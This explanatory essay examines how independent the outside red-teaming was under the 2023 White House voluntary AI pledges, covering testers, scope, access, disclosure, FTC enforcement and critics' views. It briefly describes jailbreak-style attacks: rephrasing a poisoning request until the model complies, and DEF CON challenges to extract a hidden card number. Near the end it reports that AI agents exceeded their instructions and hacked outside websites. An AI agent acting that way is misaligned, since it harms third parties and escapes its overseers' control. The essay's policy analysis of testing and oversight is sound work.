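# Doubts about the independence of red-teaming and outside testing in the 2023 White House AI pledges

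## The 2023 pledges and the terms of outside testing

On 21 July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety of their most powerful new artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of that day's official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to test new systems before public release, with independent experts doing part of the testing. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported for CNN that most of the companies already ran such tests in-house, but that this was the first time all of them had agreed to let outsiders test before release.

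The promises concern generative models, programs that learn from very large collections of text, images or sound and produce similar material on request. The best known is the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers do not write such a model's behaviour rule by rule, so they have to test each new one to find out what it will do, including for someone with bad intentions. In 2023 the White House admitted it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, then director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, called this "a bad place to be in", according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*.

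### Why the White House asked for promises

Talks began in May 2023, when President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text took about two months to negotiate, during which officials also consulted safety and ethics specialists outside the industry. Officials had no AI statute to apply, and the law firm Morrison Foerster told its clients that summer that Congress was still gathering information and was not close to passing a national AI law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) attributed the choice of voluntary commitments partly to concern that the regulatory process would move too slowly for the technology.

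Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Axios (2023) that the government needed legislation to build the expertise it lacked and to gain the authority to hold companies to account. Officials called the pledges a "bridge to regulation". Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed AI policy, told CNN that he expected the outside testing to prepare the way for government oversight.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which contains the pledges, describes them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The document contains no penalties, and officials acknowledged to CNN that they had no enforcement mechanism. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2023), Zients promised to use "every lever that we have", but the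 same report noted that the White House had no exact outline for doing so.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024, according to a White House (2024) fact sheet dated the 26th, bringing the total to sixteen. Apple had presented its first big AI products the month before, and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Tech Brew (2024) that signing was "a natural outgrowth of that".

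The September group signed a slightly different text. In July, the commitments that mention particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), set the threshold at the signatory's own best model instead. A firm such as Adobe or Salesforce might never build the most powerful model in the world, so the July wording might not have required it to test anything. The September wording required testing whenever the firm built a model clearly more powerful than its previous best.

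In the autumn of 2023, Biden built on the pledges with an executive order that instructed federal agencies on AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the pledges stayed in place after the order was rescinded.

### The eight commitments

Three of the eight bear directly on testing, and the list below marks them. In the order of the July text, the companies promised to:

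1. Have both their own staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, which means attacking them on purpose to find their weaknesses. *(Testing)*
2. Work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous new abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that anyone would need in order to copy it, against theft by outsiders or staff.
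4. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find and responsibly report flaws. *(Testing)*
5. Develop watermarks or similar means of showing that a picture, video or recording came from an AI system.
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, limits and proper uses, including results of safety tests. *(Testing)*
7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
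8. Build advanced AI to help with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

Red-teaming happens mostly before release. The bounties apply afterwards, because the companies accepted that weaknesses can survive even robust red-teaming. The public would learn from the reports what the testing had found. Developers usually call these reports system cards or model cards.

### Red-teaming and audits

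Suppose a homeowner asks a friend to try to break into the house while the family is away. The friend tries the windows, looks for a spare key, and calls the neighbour pretending to be the plumber. If she gets in, the homeowner knows what to fix, but if she fails, he knows only that one person couldn't get in using those tricks in one afternoon.

Red-teaming an AI model works in much the same way. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's briefing on the pledges, describes it as simulating attacks or misuse to develop ways of preventing them. A tester might pose as someone planning a poisoning and keep rephrasing the request until the model gives instructions it should refuse. Another might check whether the model can find and exploit a software vulnerability. Red-teaming is good at finding faults but, for the same reason as with the house,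 poor at proving there are none.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that the auditor has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. In the household version, an inspector from the insurance company arrives with a list (approved locks, a working alarm) and either signs the certificate or does not. The inspector may be far less inventive than the friend, but the insurer can rely on the certificate, whereas the friend reports only to the homeowner. "Evaluation" is broader than either term and covers any measurement of what a model can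 do or how a company behaves.

The companies promised red-teaming in the July text, which does not contain the word "audit". A company could do a great deal of red-teaming, conscientiously, without anyone outside ever receiving a verdict. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reported that companies needed no approval from specific outside groups before releasing a model, and that they had to report risks such as bias but not eliminate them.

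### Who does the testing

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI auditing in the European Union, classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the developer, and the same categories apply to red-teaming. In a first-party audit, the developer's own organisation does the work. In a second-party audit, the developer hires a contractor, such as a big consulting firm. In a third-party audit, an independent organisation that has no contract with the developer does the work.

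Few people keep to this usage. Axios said the White House plan called for "third-party, independent experts", but an expert hired by the developer would be a second party under the paper's scheme. Brundage and colleagues call an assessment third-party even when the assessor works under a private contract with the developer. "Outside tester" is a safer term because it covers any person or body that the developer does not employ, whether or not the developer chose or paid them, and doesn't imply any degree of independence.

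Brundage and colleagues observe that assessors with no conflict of interest often lack the access they would need to judge a model's risks. A university group with no contract can usually test a model only as a customer would, by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. Researchers call this black-box access, because the group cannot see the weights, the training or the company's internal documents. The group also has to wait until the model is on the market. Testing before release requires pre-deployment access, which the developer can refuse where no law compels it to grant it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* treats formal access as a condition of the audits it proposes.

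### Five questions about independence

A tester can therefore be independent in one respect and dependent in another. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the testers can use their own judgement about methods and findings, and can make the findings known, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and the access. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on audits of algorithms, warned against rushing into AI audits without considering, among other things, the auditor's scope, independence and access. These points, and those of Brundage and colleagues about money and selection, can be reduced to five questions to ask about any test.

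- Who selects the tester? A developer with a free choice can pick someone agreeable, or fail to invite back someone who was not. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.
- Who pays? A tester who hopes for the next contract has a reason to go easy on this one. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, and they want payment models that leave auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.
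- Who sets the scope? Whoever decides which dangers to look for, and by what methods, also decides what the test will miss. A friend who may try only the front door will never find the open cellar window.
- What access does the tester get? It can run from black-box use of a finished product to the weights, the training records and interviews with staff. Time belongs here too, since a tester with three days can do less than one with three months.
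- Who decides what is published? If the developer can hold back a bad result, the test may still lead to a repair, but the public learns nothing from it.

The terms of outside testing can vary independently. A paid contractor might keep the right to publish everything, while an unpaid professor gives up that right in exchange for early access to the model. Adan and colleagues describe a joint testing exercise that government AI institutes held in 2025, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers helped set the scope by building test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. They also translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors of the report. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models itself, so its team had no documented hands-on access.

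The same paper covers twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them reached no more than partial independence in any of the projects. These projects differ from a secret pre-release test at a large American company, and Adan and colleagues judged them from documents alone. The findings are still a reason to ask about access, even when a tester was free to design the test.

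Critics of the 2023 pledges objected that they left too much of the outside testing under the companies' control. A signatory could choose its own testers, decide what they would look at, and control what it disclosed afterwards. The pledges gave neither the government nor any independent auditor a right to examine a model. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press on the day of the announcement that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

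## What the text required of testers, scope, access and disclosure

The White House released two documents about the pledges on 21 July 2023. The fact sheet, which AGORA archived, summarises each promise in a sentence or two. The three-page *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains a preamble and the full wording of the eight commitments. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces that wording on the company's website, without the preamble.

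The two documents differ on timing as well as on points that matter for independence. In the fact sheet, the companies promise to test their systems "before their release", but commitment 1, which covers red-teaming, sets no deadline. The omission probably changes little, because commitment 6 refers to testing a model's "fitness for deployment", which implies testing before deployment.

### Who counted as an independent expert

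Commitment 1 begins with a promise of "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The companies also promise to develop a detailed red-teaming regime, "including drawing on independent domain experts".

The fact sheet is stronger here because it has independent experts do part of the testing. Under the fuller wording, a company draws on experts while it develops its red-teaming regime. It could do that by paying a virologist to write questions that its own staff then put to the model, without the virologist ever using the model. The word "external" in the opening line counts against this reading, because a red team made up entirely of employees is hard to call external, but it doesn't settle how much of the work outsiders have to do.

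Neither document defines "independent" or sets a number of experts, beyond using the plural. Neither has a rule on who selects or pays the experts, so the company decides both. A university biologist with no ties to the company would qualify, but on this wording a consultant who earned most of a year's income from it might also qualify. The word "domain" is more informative because it at least requires testers to know their subject, whether that is toxins or software vulnerabilities.

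Critics asked in July who would do the testing. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated the phrase "in part by independent experts" and still did not define it.

### What the tests had to cover

The text is at its most specific on subject matter. In designing their red-teaming, the companies promised to give "significant attention" to five areas:

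1. Biological, chemical and radiological dangers, such as a model making weapons easier to develop or obtain.
2. Cyber abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities and exploiting them.
3. What happens when a model can use tools and interact with other systems, including physical ones.
4. Whether a model can make copies of itself.
5. Harms to society, such as bias and discrimination.

The September version, in the White House document *Voluntary AI Commitments*, adds that these areas matter "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier is sensible for a company like Adobe, whose image generator is unlikely to replicate itself, but it also lets the company decide what is relevant.

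Beyond the list, the companies could decide for themselves how to test. The text set no minimum test, duration or pass mark. WilmerHale told its clients that there was no common series of tests or benchmarks. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the signatories, found that none of the eight commitments specified what counted as satisfactory conduct, and asked how much internal or external red-teaming the White House had wanted. Without a pass mark, a company could release a model that had failed every test and still have done the red-teaming it promised.

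The phrase "models or systems" also allows testing of either the trained network itself (the model) or the finished product (the system), which usually has filters that block some requests and answers. Testing only the product may not show what the model could do if a thief removed the filters, and testing only the model won't reveal gaps in the filters. The companies did not promise that testers would examine the same version that the public would later get.

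Some of this vagueness is excusable. Commitment 1 describes safety testing as "an open area of scientific inquiry", which was true in 2023, and a pass mark written that summer might have locked in a poor test for years. The other gaps are harder to excuse, because requiring that testers get a month with the final version, or that companies disclose what they paid the testers, needed no new science.

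### Which models the promises covered

The red-teaming, bounty and reporting commitments apply only to models or systems "within scope". The July text limits the scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and names GPT-4 and four other models as examples of that frontier. In September the threshold became "the current most advanced model produced by the company".

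The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose someone could score every model's overall power on a single scale, and the best model on the market scores 100.

| Situation | Company's own best model | New release | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller firm improves its product | 60 | 80 | Not covered | Covered |
| A leading firm overtakes the market | 100 | 110 | Covered | Covered |
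| A leading firm keeps its best model in-house and releases a weaker one | 120 | 110 | Covered | Not covered |

The top row shows why the White House needed new wording for the September group. The bottom row shows an odd result of that wording, which compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whereas the July examples are all released models. A company with a stronger unreleased model could argue that its next public model falls outside the September pledge, even if the public model outperforms everything on the market. This problem was unlikely to arise for the September signatories in 2023, because most of them were not at the forefront of AI development.

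Neither text gives a scale for measuring whether a model is "overall more powerful", and a new model can be better than its rivals at programming but worse at biology. The company makes the comparison and doesn't need anyone else to agree with it.

The word "current" is ambiguous too. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and nearly every large model from the July signatories eventually exceeds it. If it refers to the day of each new release, the threshold rises with the industry, and a model that easily beats GPT-4 but trails the best rival of its day is exempt. The list of named models supports the fixed threshold, while the word "frontier" supports the moving one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* took the clause to mean the next generation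 of models, which doesn't settle which reading is right.

In commitment 1, the companies promised red-teaming for "major public releases", and in commitment 6 they promised reports for "significant" ones, but the text gives no criteria for either word. Neither commitment would cover a model that a company used only internally, however powerful it was.

### Access for governments and auditors

No clause in either version gives a government body or an independent auditor the right to examine a model. In commitment 2, the companies promise to "work toward" sharing information about risks and to set up or join a forum for developing common standards. The forum "can facilitate" sharing information about new risks, so the companies could join one and share very little. Under the same commitment, they "will engage closely with governments", civil society and academia "as appropriate".

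A company could satisfy the information-sharing pledge by holding regular meetings with the government or by giving it a new model months before release. Some companies later gave officials early access, but a company that refused an official's request for a model would not have broken the pledge. In the September version, the forum shares information only in a manner consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". Companies write many of their own contracts, so the limit on contractual obligations gives them some control over what they can share.

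Only commitment 4 applies to outsiders who want to look for faults without an invitation. Companies could meet it with new "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", or by adding their AI systems to their existing bounty programmes for software bugs. Such programmes can attract people the company would not have thought to hire. But the company still writes the rules and decides which faults earn a reward, and commitment 4 does not protect researchers whose testing breaks the terms of service. Wang and colleagues cite Longpre and colleagues (2024), who argued that company policies discouraged outsiders from reporting faults, partly because researchers feared legal action.

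Commitment 3 may have worked against deep access for auditors. To prevent theft, it has the companies restrict unreleased model weights to people "whose job function requires it". An auditor's job could in principle require the weights, but a company that preferred not to share them could cite the pledge as a reason to refuse.

### What the companies had to publish

The July document required the companies to disclose some of their test results. Three of its passages concern publication, and some are stronger than others.

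The broadest statement on testing and disclosure is in the preamble, which says a company's duties include having its systems tested externally, assessing their risks and "making the results of those assessments public". These are duties the White House thought companies had, and the preamble calls the commitments "an important first step" toward living up to them. The preamble is therefore good evidence of what the White House wanted, but weaker evidence of what the companies agreed to do. The September document has no such preamble.

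The other two passages are in the commitments themselves. Under commitment 1, companies promise to tell the public about their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in transparency reports. Under commitment 6, they promise a public report on each significant new model that they release and that falls within scope. Each report "should include" the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of any adversarial testing (another name for red-teaming) that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for release. Strictly, both commitments require public disclosure, although Wang and colleagues treat commitment 6 as the only one that does. Companies fulfil both through the same reports.

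The one exception is that companies need to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid, since few people would want a system card to explain which questions got a model to describe nerve gas production. The exception covers the safety evaluations but not the results of adversarial testing, although a company would no doubt apply it to both. The company also decides what is responsible to disclose. It could have good reasons to withhold a recipe, but it could also hide the fact that the model had produced one, and readers could not tell which it had done.

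The critics have a stronger case about who controls publication. The company writes the report, and its testers have no right to publish their own findings, see the company's summary before it appears, or object if the summary leaves out the worst problems they found. No outside body checks the report against the test records. WilmerHale noted that commitment 6 does not specify how often reports must appear or how detailed they must be.

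### A minimal test, clause by clause

Suppose a company called Larkfield signed the pledges in July 2023 and now has a new model that outperforms every other model on the market. It hires a chemist, a biosecurity specialist and a software security specialist as consultants for two weeks, and they sign a confidentiality agreement. Larkfield gives them a version of the model from a month before the final one, while its own staff test for all five listed dangers.

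On release day, Larkfield publishes a system card with the usual account of the model's abilities and limits. In the card's one paragraph on red-teaming, Larkfield says that staff and outside experts tested the model for serious risks and that the company addressed the problems they found. Has Larkfield broken its pledge?

Larkfield has not broken commitment 1 in its choice of testers. The three consultants work outside the company and know their fields. Larkfield chose and paid them, but the commitment doesn't forbid that.

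Larkfield probably also meets the pledge on the scope of testing. The promise to give significant attention to five areas applies to the company's red-teaming as a whole, so its staff can cover bias and self-copying while the consultants cover chemical, biological and cyber risks. Two weeks is short for a "detailed" regime, but the text sets no minimum, so Larkfield can cite its staff's work and call the whole effort detailed.

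The earlier version is harder to judge. Commitment 1 promises a red-teaming regime for each major release, and a reasonable reader would expect outsiders to have tested something close to the released model. Larkfield has a decent defence if it spent the last month fixing minor faults. But if it spent that time connecting the model to the internet and teaching it to run programs, no outsider has tested the public model in any useful sense, and it would be generous to call that compliance.

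The confidentiality agreement does not break any promise, because the testers never had a right to publish. Larkfield's failure to show the model to any government does not break one either, since Larkfield can say that engagement was not "appropriate" this time.

Larkfield's main problem is its single paragraph, which contains almost nothing about procedures, such as how long the consultants had or what they tried. It also leaves out the results, because "addressed the problems" doesn't specify what the problems were or whether the repairs worked. Wang and colleagues denied Amazon a point for much the same reason, since it had reported using internal and external red-teaming but not what the red-teaming found. Larkfield could reply that reports only "should" include results, but that is a weak answer because the company promised in the same commitment to publish the report.

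So Larkfield has broken its commitment on disclosure, and possibly on the version it tested. It could fix the disclosure failure in an afternoon by adding a page on what the consultants did and found, but that would not make the testing longer, broader or more independent.

### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the pledges

The pledges contain no penalties, but a company that breaks a public promise may still violate consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive business practices. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that signatories who failed to keep the pledges could face action under it. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), published by the law firm Kelley Drye four days after the announcement, argued at greater length that the FTC could enforce the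 pledges and probably would.

Under the FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Larkfield might object that it made its promise to the White House, not to its customers. Kelley Drye addressed this objection by noting that company officials affirmed the commitments in public and that several companies repeated them on their own websites. The FTC had also brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. Materiality should be the easiest part to prove, because the FTC presumes that express claims and information about safety are material.

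Vague wording is a bigger obstacle, though not an absolute one. The FTC looks at the net impression a statement leaves, and a seller is liable if reasonable consumers could take the statement in a false way, even if they could also take it in a true one. Someone who hears that independent experts test a model may well assume the company doesn't pay them. But the FTC would have to show that this reading was reasonable, perhaps with survey evidence, and Larkfield would answer that it had hired experts exactly as promised. Kelley Drye conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies "wiggle room", and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements, but it thought the promises of testing and public reporting were specific enough to act on.

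The FTC would have a stronger case against a false statement about a particular test than against a superficial test. If Larkfield's system card claimed that the consultants had examined the final version, the FTC could check that claim against the records without having to decide what "independent" means.

The FTC's 2012 case against Google followed this pattern. According to the FTC (2012), Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place certain advertising cookies, then placed them. The complaint also mentioned Google's claim to belong to an industry group with a voluntary code of conduct, but it mainly concerned the specific statement about cookies. Google paid $22.5 million without admitting a violation.

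That figure overstates the threat for a first offence. Google paid a civil penalty because the FTC charged it with violating an existing order from 2011. According to the FTC's summary of its powers (2025), the agency can seek a cease-and-desist order or ask a court for an injunction. Civil penalties generally apply when a company has violated an earlier order or an existing FTC rule. A signatory with no earlier order against it would therefore most likely be ordered to stop misleading people. State authorities could also bring cases under laws that Kelley Drye called virtually identical.

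An investigation could be more useful than the penalty. The FTC can demand documents, testimony and written answers from a company, and go to court if the company refuses. It could obtain Larkfield's contract with the consultants and whatever they reported, which the pledges gave no outsider a right to see. But it can do this only after it has decided to investigate, usually in private, and quite possibly long after the model is in use.

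The question became less theoretical in July 2026, when the FTC proposed a policy on companies that steer their AI systems' answers in ways consumers would not expect. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the proposal stated expressly that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. After examining what the major AI providers had promised, the International Center for Law & Economics objected that the FTC might lack a viable basis for enforcement. Its objection concerned answers, not safety testing, but a case about the pledges would also need a clear promise.

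On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Several companies had recently disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. By mid-October the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). The FTC's spokesperson declined to give details when confirming the investigation, so the investigation is not yet evidence that the agency means to enforce the 2023 pledges.

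## What critics and defenders said in 2023

Most critics of the pledges in 2023 objected that they were voluntary. Fewer doubted that the testing would be independent. The same people often made both complaints, but the two problems call for different remedies. Congress could have made the pledges binding without making the testers any more independent, and a company could have chosen independent testers without being legally required to.

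### Nobody had named the testers

Other reporters besides O'Brien and Miller noticed on 21 July that the pledges did not name the auditors. In Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), NPR described one planned test at a hacking convention but otherwise found no clear outline of who the outside checkers would be or how they would be selected. The London law firm Slaughter and May wrote in a note on the announcement that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the commitment gave no detail on what the testing would look like or who would do it.

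Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge...*, a Fortune column of 25 July, went further, asking who the independent experts would be, what tests they would run, and who would determine their independence and expertise. Publishing the testers' names would have answered the reporters but not Kahn, because a company could still have picked testers it liked. A Meta spokesperson told Kahn that the company's own experts and "select external partners", whom the column does not name, had helped to identify harmful prompts for its Llama 2 model.

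White House officials could point to the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas that August. Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) described the event in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society. More than 2,200 people attacked models from eight developers, including four of the seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). They worked in 50-minute slots on 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or claim to be a licensed therapist. Judges accepted about half the submissions as showing a weakness, and more than a thousand submissions extracted the card number.

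A strength of the DEF CON event was that the companies did not choose the testers. Its scope was weaker, because the organisers had set the challenges in advance and testers could not look for other weaknesses. The models also included GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which the public could already use. The event therefore showed that companies could tolerate a crowd of strangers attacking their products, but it did not set a precedent for testing a model before release.

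### The companies helped to write their own test

Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the companies wanted to help "essentially develop the test by which they will be graded". Tech Brew published the remark the week after the announcement, in *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. Nonnecke was also sceptical because the companies had recently cut their trust and safety teams.

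The companies had spent two months negotiating the pledges, and on 26 July four of them (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that one of the forum's aims was to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". This meant that an industry body would help decide what counted as an independent evaluation.

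Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the DEF CON event, criticised the forum in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023). Chowdhury said that relying on model-builders to understand the harms of their own models was like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. Chowdhury preferred a body that included companies but did not depend on their goodwill, and cited Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation, as a partial example. Meta pays into a trust, which decides how to spend the money and who sits on the board. The members earn a proper salary, and their decisions are enforceable.

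Chowdhury was not discussing the testers in the pledges, but a similar trust could pay them. A company would then fund its testers without being able to cut off the money after a bad report. (As the head of an organisation that helped to run outside tests, Chowdhury also had an interest in there being more of them.)

Tomo Lazovich also worried that the companies would decide what "safe" meant for their own models, in Northeastern University's *Leading Tech Companies Sign White House Pledge to Develop Responsible AI Testing* (2023), a set of nine short reactions from its researchers. Even a tester whom the company neither chose nor paid would be of limited use if the company had set the standard for passing.

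In the companies' defence, no finished test existed for anyone else to impose. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also at Northeastern, said that nobody knew how to do the external testing the White House wanted, because the risks went well beyond cybersecurity. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes a similar observation by Caleb Withers. He saw no straightforward way to find all of a model's dangerous abilities, and welcomed the emphasis on third-party testing for that reason. This lack of knowledge justified consulting the people who built the models, but not letting them make the final decision.

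### Red-teaming without anyone to check it

On 11 August, Mozilla's vice president for public policy called the endorsement of internal and external red-teaming encouraging in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023). But Griffin argued that the exercises would be less effective without independent experts to validate them.

Griffin wanted someone to check the tests. A defender could reply that the White House had promised independent experts, but under the pledges those experts would take part in the tests. A chemist who spends a week attacking a model can report which attacks worked, but may not know whether the company supplied the right version or reported the results accurately. The pledges gave nobody else the job of finding out.

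In an October brief, Friedler and colleagues assessed red-teaming as a method, not the pledges, but several of their conclusions apply. They held that outside groups need "full and transparent access" to a system to red-team it effectively, and that testers should disclose what they find. They also warned against using red-teaming as a seal of approval, because it tests a system only against the attacks that someone tried.

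Friedler and colleagues concluded that red-teaming works best when everyone can agree that an attack has succeeded, as when a model reveals a credit card number. It works badly for fairness, because people can disagree about whether the same answer is fair. This was a problem for the pledges, because the July text included bias and discrimination among the subjects of red-teaming. Even fully independent testers might not have settled whether a model was biased. For such questions, Friedler and colleagues recommended adding other tools, including impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

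Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023), who later helped write the brief, had addressed the pledges directly in August in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* They observed that red-teaming was the first accountability process mentioned in the White House agreement. They thought it could help with only one of the five principles in an earlier White House document, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That principle was safe and effective systems. Red-teaming could not provide data privacy, for example, or give people a human alternative to an automated decision. In their view, only laws and enforcement could make red-teaming a useful part of accountability.

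### Bad results and earlier versions

Ee and O'Brien asked what a company would do with its test results. The pledges left open whether senior staff had to see the red-teaming findings before deciding to release a model. They also left open whether outside experts would test the version about to be released or an earlier one that further training might change.

Ee and O'Brien conceded that it was natural to assume test findings would inform release decisions. Commitment 6 supports that assumption by mentioning tests of fitness for release, although the pledges set no pass mark. The pledges contain no similar response to the concern about versions.

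Other critics wanted the companies to explain how they would deal with what testers found. Griffin suggested that the public reports include mitigation strategies and a contact point for concerns. Friedler and colleagues wanted companies to have the staff and resources for repairs in place before red-teaming began.

The gap between the version tested and the version in use was much wider for open models. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 the week the pledges were announced, and Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Outside testers might approve a model's safeguards shortly before other people removed them. The companies had promised to release weights "only when intended" and after considering the security risks. Scharre called this provision "a gaping hole" because it allowed the deliberate releases that worried him.

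### Who took part in the bargaining

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to how the White House had reached the deal, saying that a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough, according to the Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2023). Kak argued that a wider public debate would raise issues on which companies would almost certainly not volunteer promises, because the results might affect their business models. In remarks on the AI Now Institute website, Kak gave competition and discriminatory effects as examples. The companies had offered to research privacy and bias, but Kak thought plenty of research already existed and wanted accountability instead.

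Griffin likewise complained of a "glaring lack" of academic and civil society involvement. Writing for New America's Open Technology Institute on 26 July, Morar and Trivedi (2023) pointed out in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that the pledges' text left consultation with civil society to the companies' discretion. Outside groups might therefore only be able to react to reports after the companies had published them.

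The White House consulted outside safety and ethics specialists. Officials also held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, Michigan Public reported, and consulted 20 other governments, according to Bloomberg Government. Griffin's claim that others were absent was therefore too strong.

A narrower version of Kak's complaint still holds. An ethicist or a union leader could give advice, but only the companies had to agree to the final wording, so only they could refuse a clause. A rule letting someone else choose the testers, or letting testers publish their findings, would have taken some control from the companies. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested to Tech Brew that the pledges might be vague because of what the companies were willing to accept.

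### Whether the tests covered the right risks

Bender objected mainly to the July text's choice of risks, not to who did the testing. The text directed attention to models that use tools or interact with other systems, and to models that might copy themselves. Bender told Tech Brew that this did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks", and suspected that it came from hype about language models as a step toward an artificial general intelligence that might take over. Lazovich also worried that talk of distant catastrophe could obscure present harms, such as misinformation and poor performance for marginalised groups.

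If these critics were right, better testers would not have helped much, because they would have been testing for the wrong things. But the July list also included bias and discrimination, so it did not ignore present harms. Tool use has also become a practical concern since then, as AI agents have hacked outside websites. Bender also guessed that Nvidia and IBM might be missing from the agreement because they took less part in the hype. Both signed in September, when the list was much the same.

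Senator Mark Warner was more concerned about which models would not be tested. In a letter to Biden on 24 July, Warner (2023) praised the pledges but noted that they largely applied to the companies' most advanced products. He wanted the White House to extend them to less capable models, which he said could be misused most often, partly because more people used them. Tim Fist of CNAS agreed that narrower systems needed regulating, but thought it nearly impossible to get promises from everyone who could build one.

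### Doubts about the testers and doubts about voluntary rules

Many critics attacked the pledges' lack of legal force and ignored the testing arrangements. James Steyer, head of the child-safety group Common Sense Media, said that many tech companies did not "actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted Congress and federal regulators to impose enforceable rules (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described the companies' adherence as patchy.

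The complaint came from more than one political side. Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the commitment was "toothless". At Northeastern, Raman Chandrasekar doubted that self-regulation would work with billions at stake, Yakov Bart objected that nothing ensured the companies would keep their promises, and Usama Fayyad preferred requirements to pledges.

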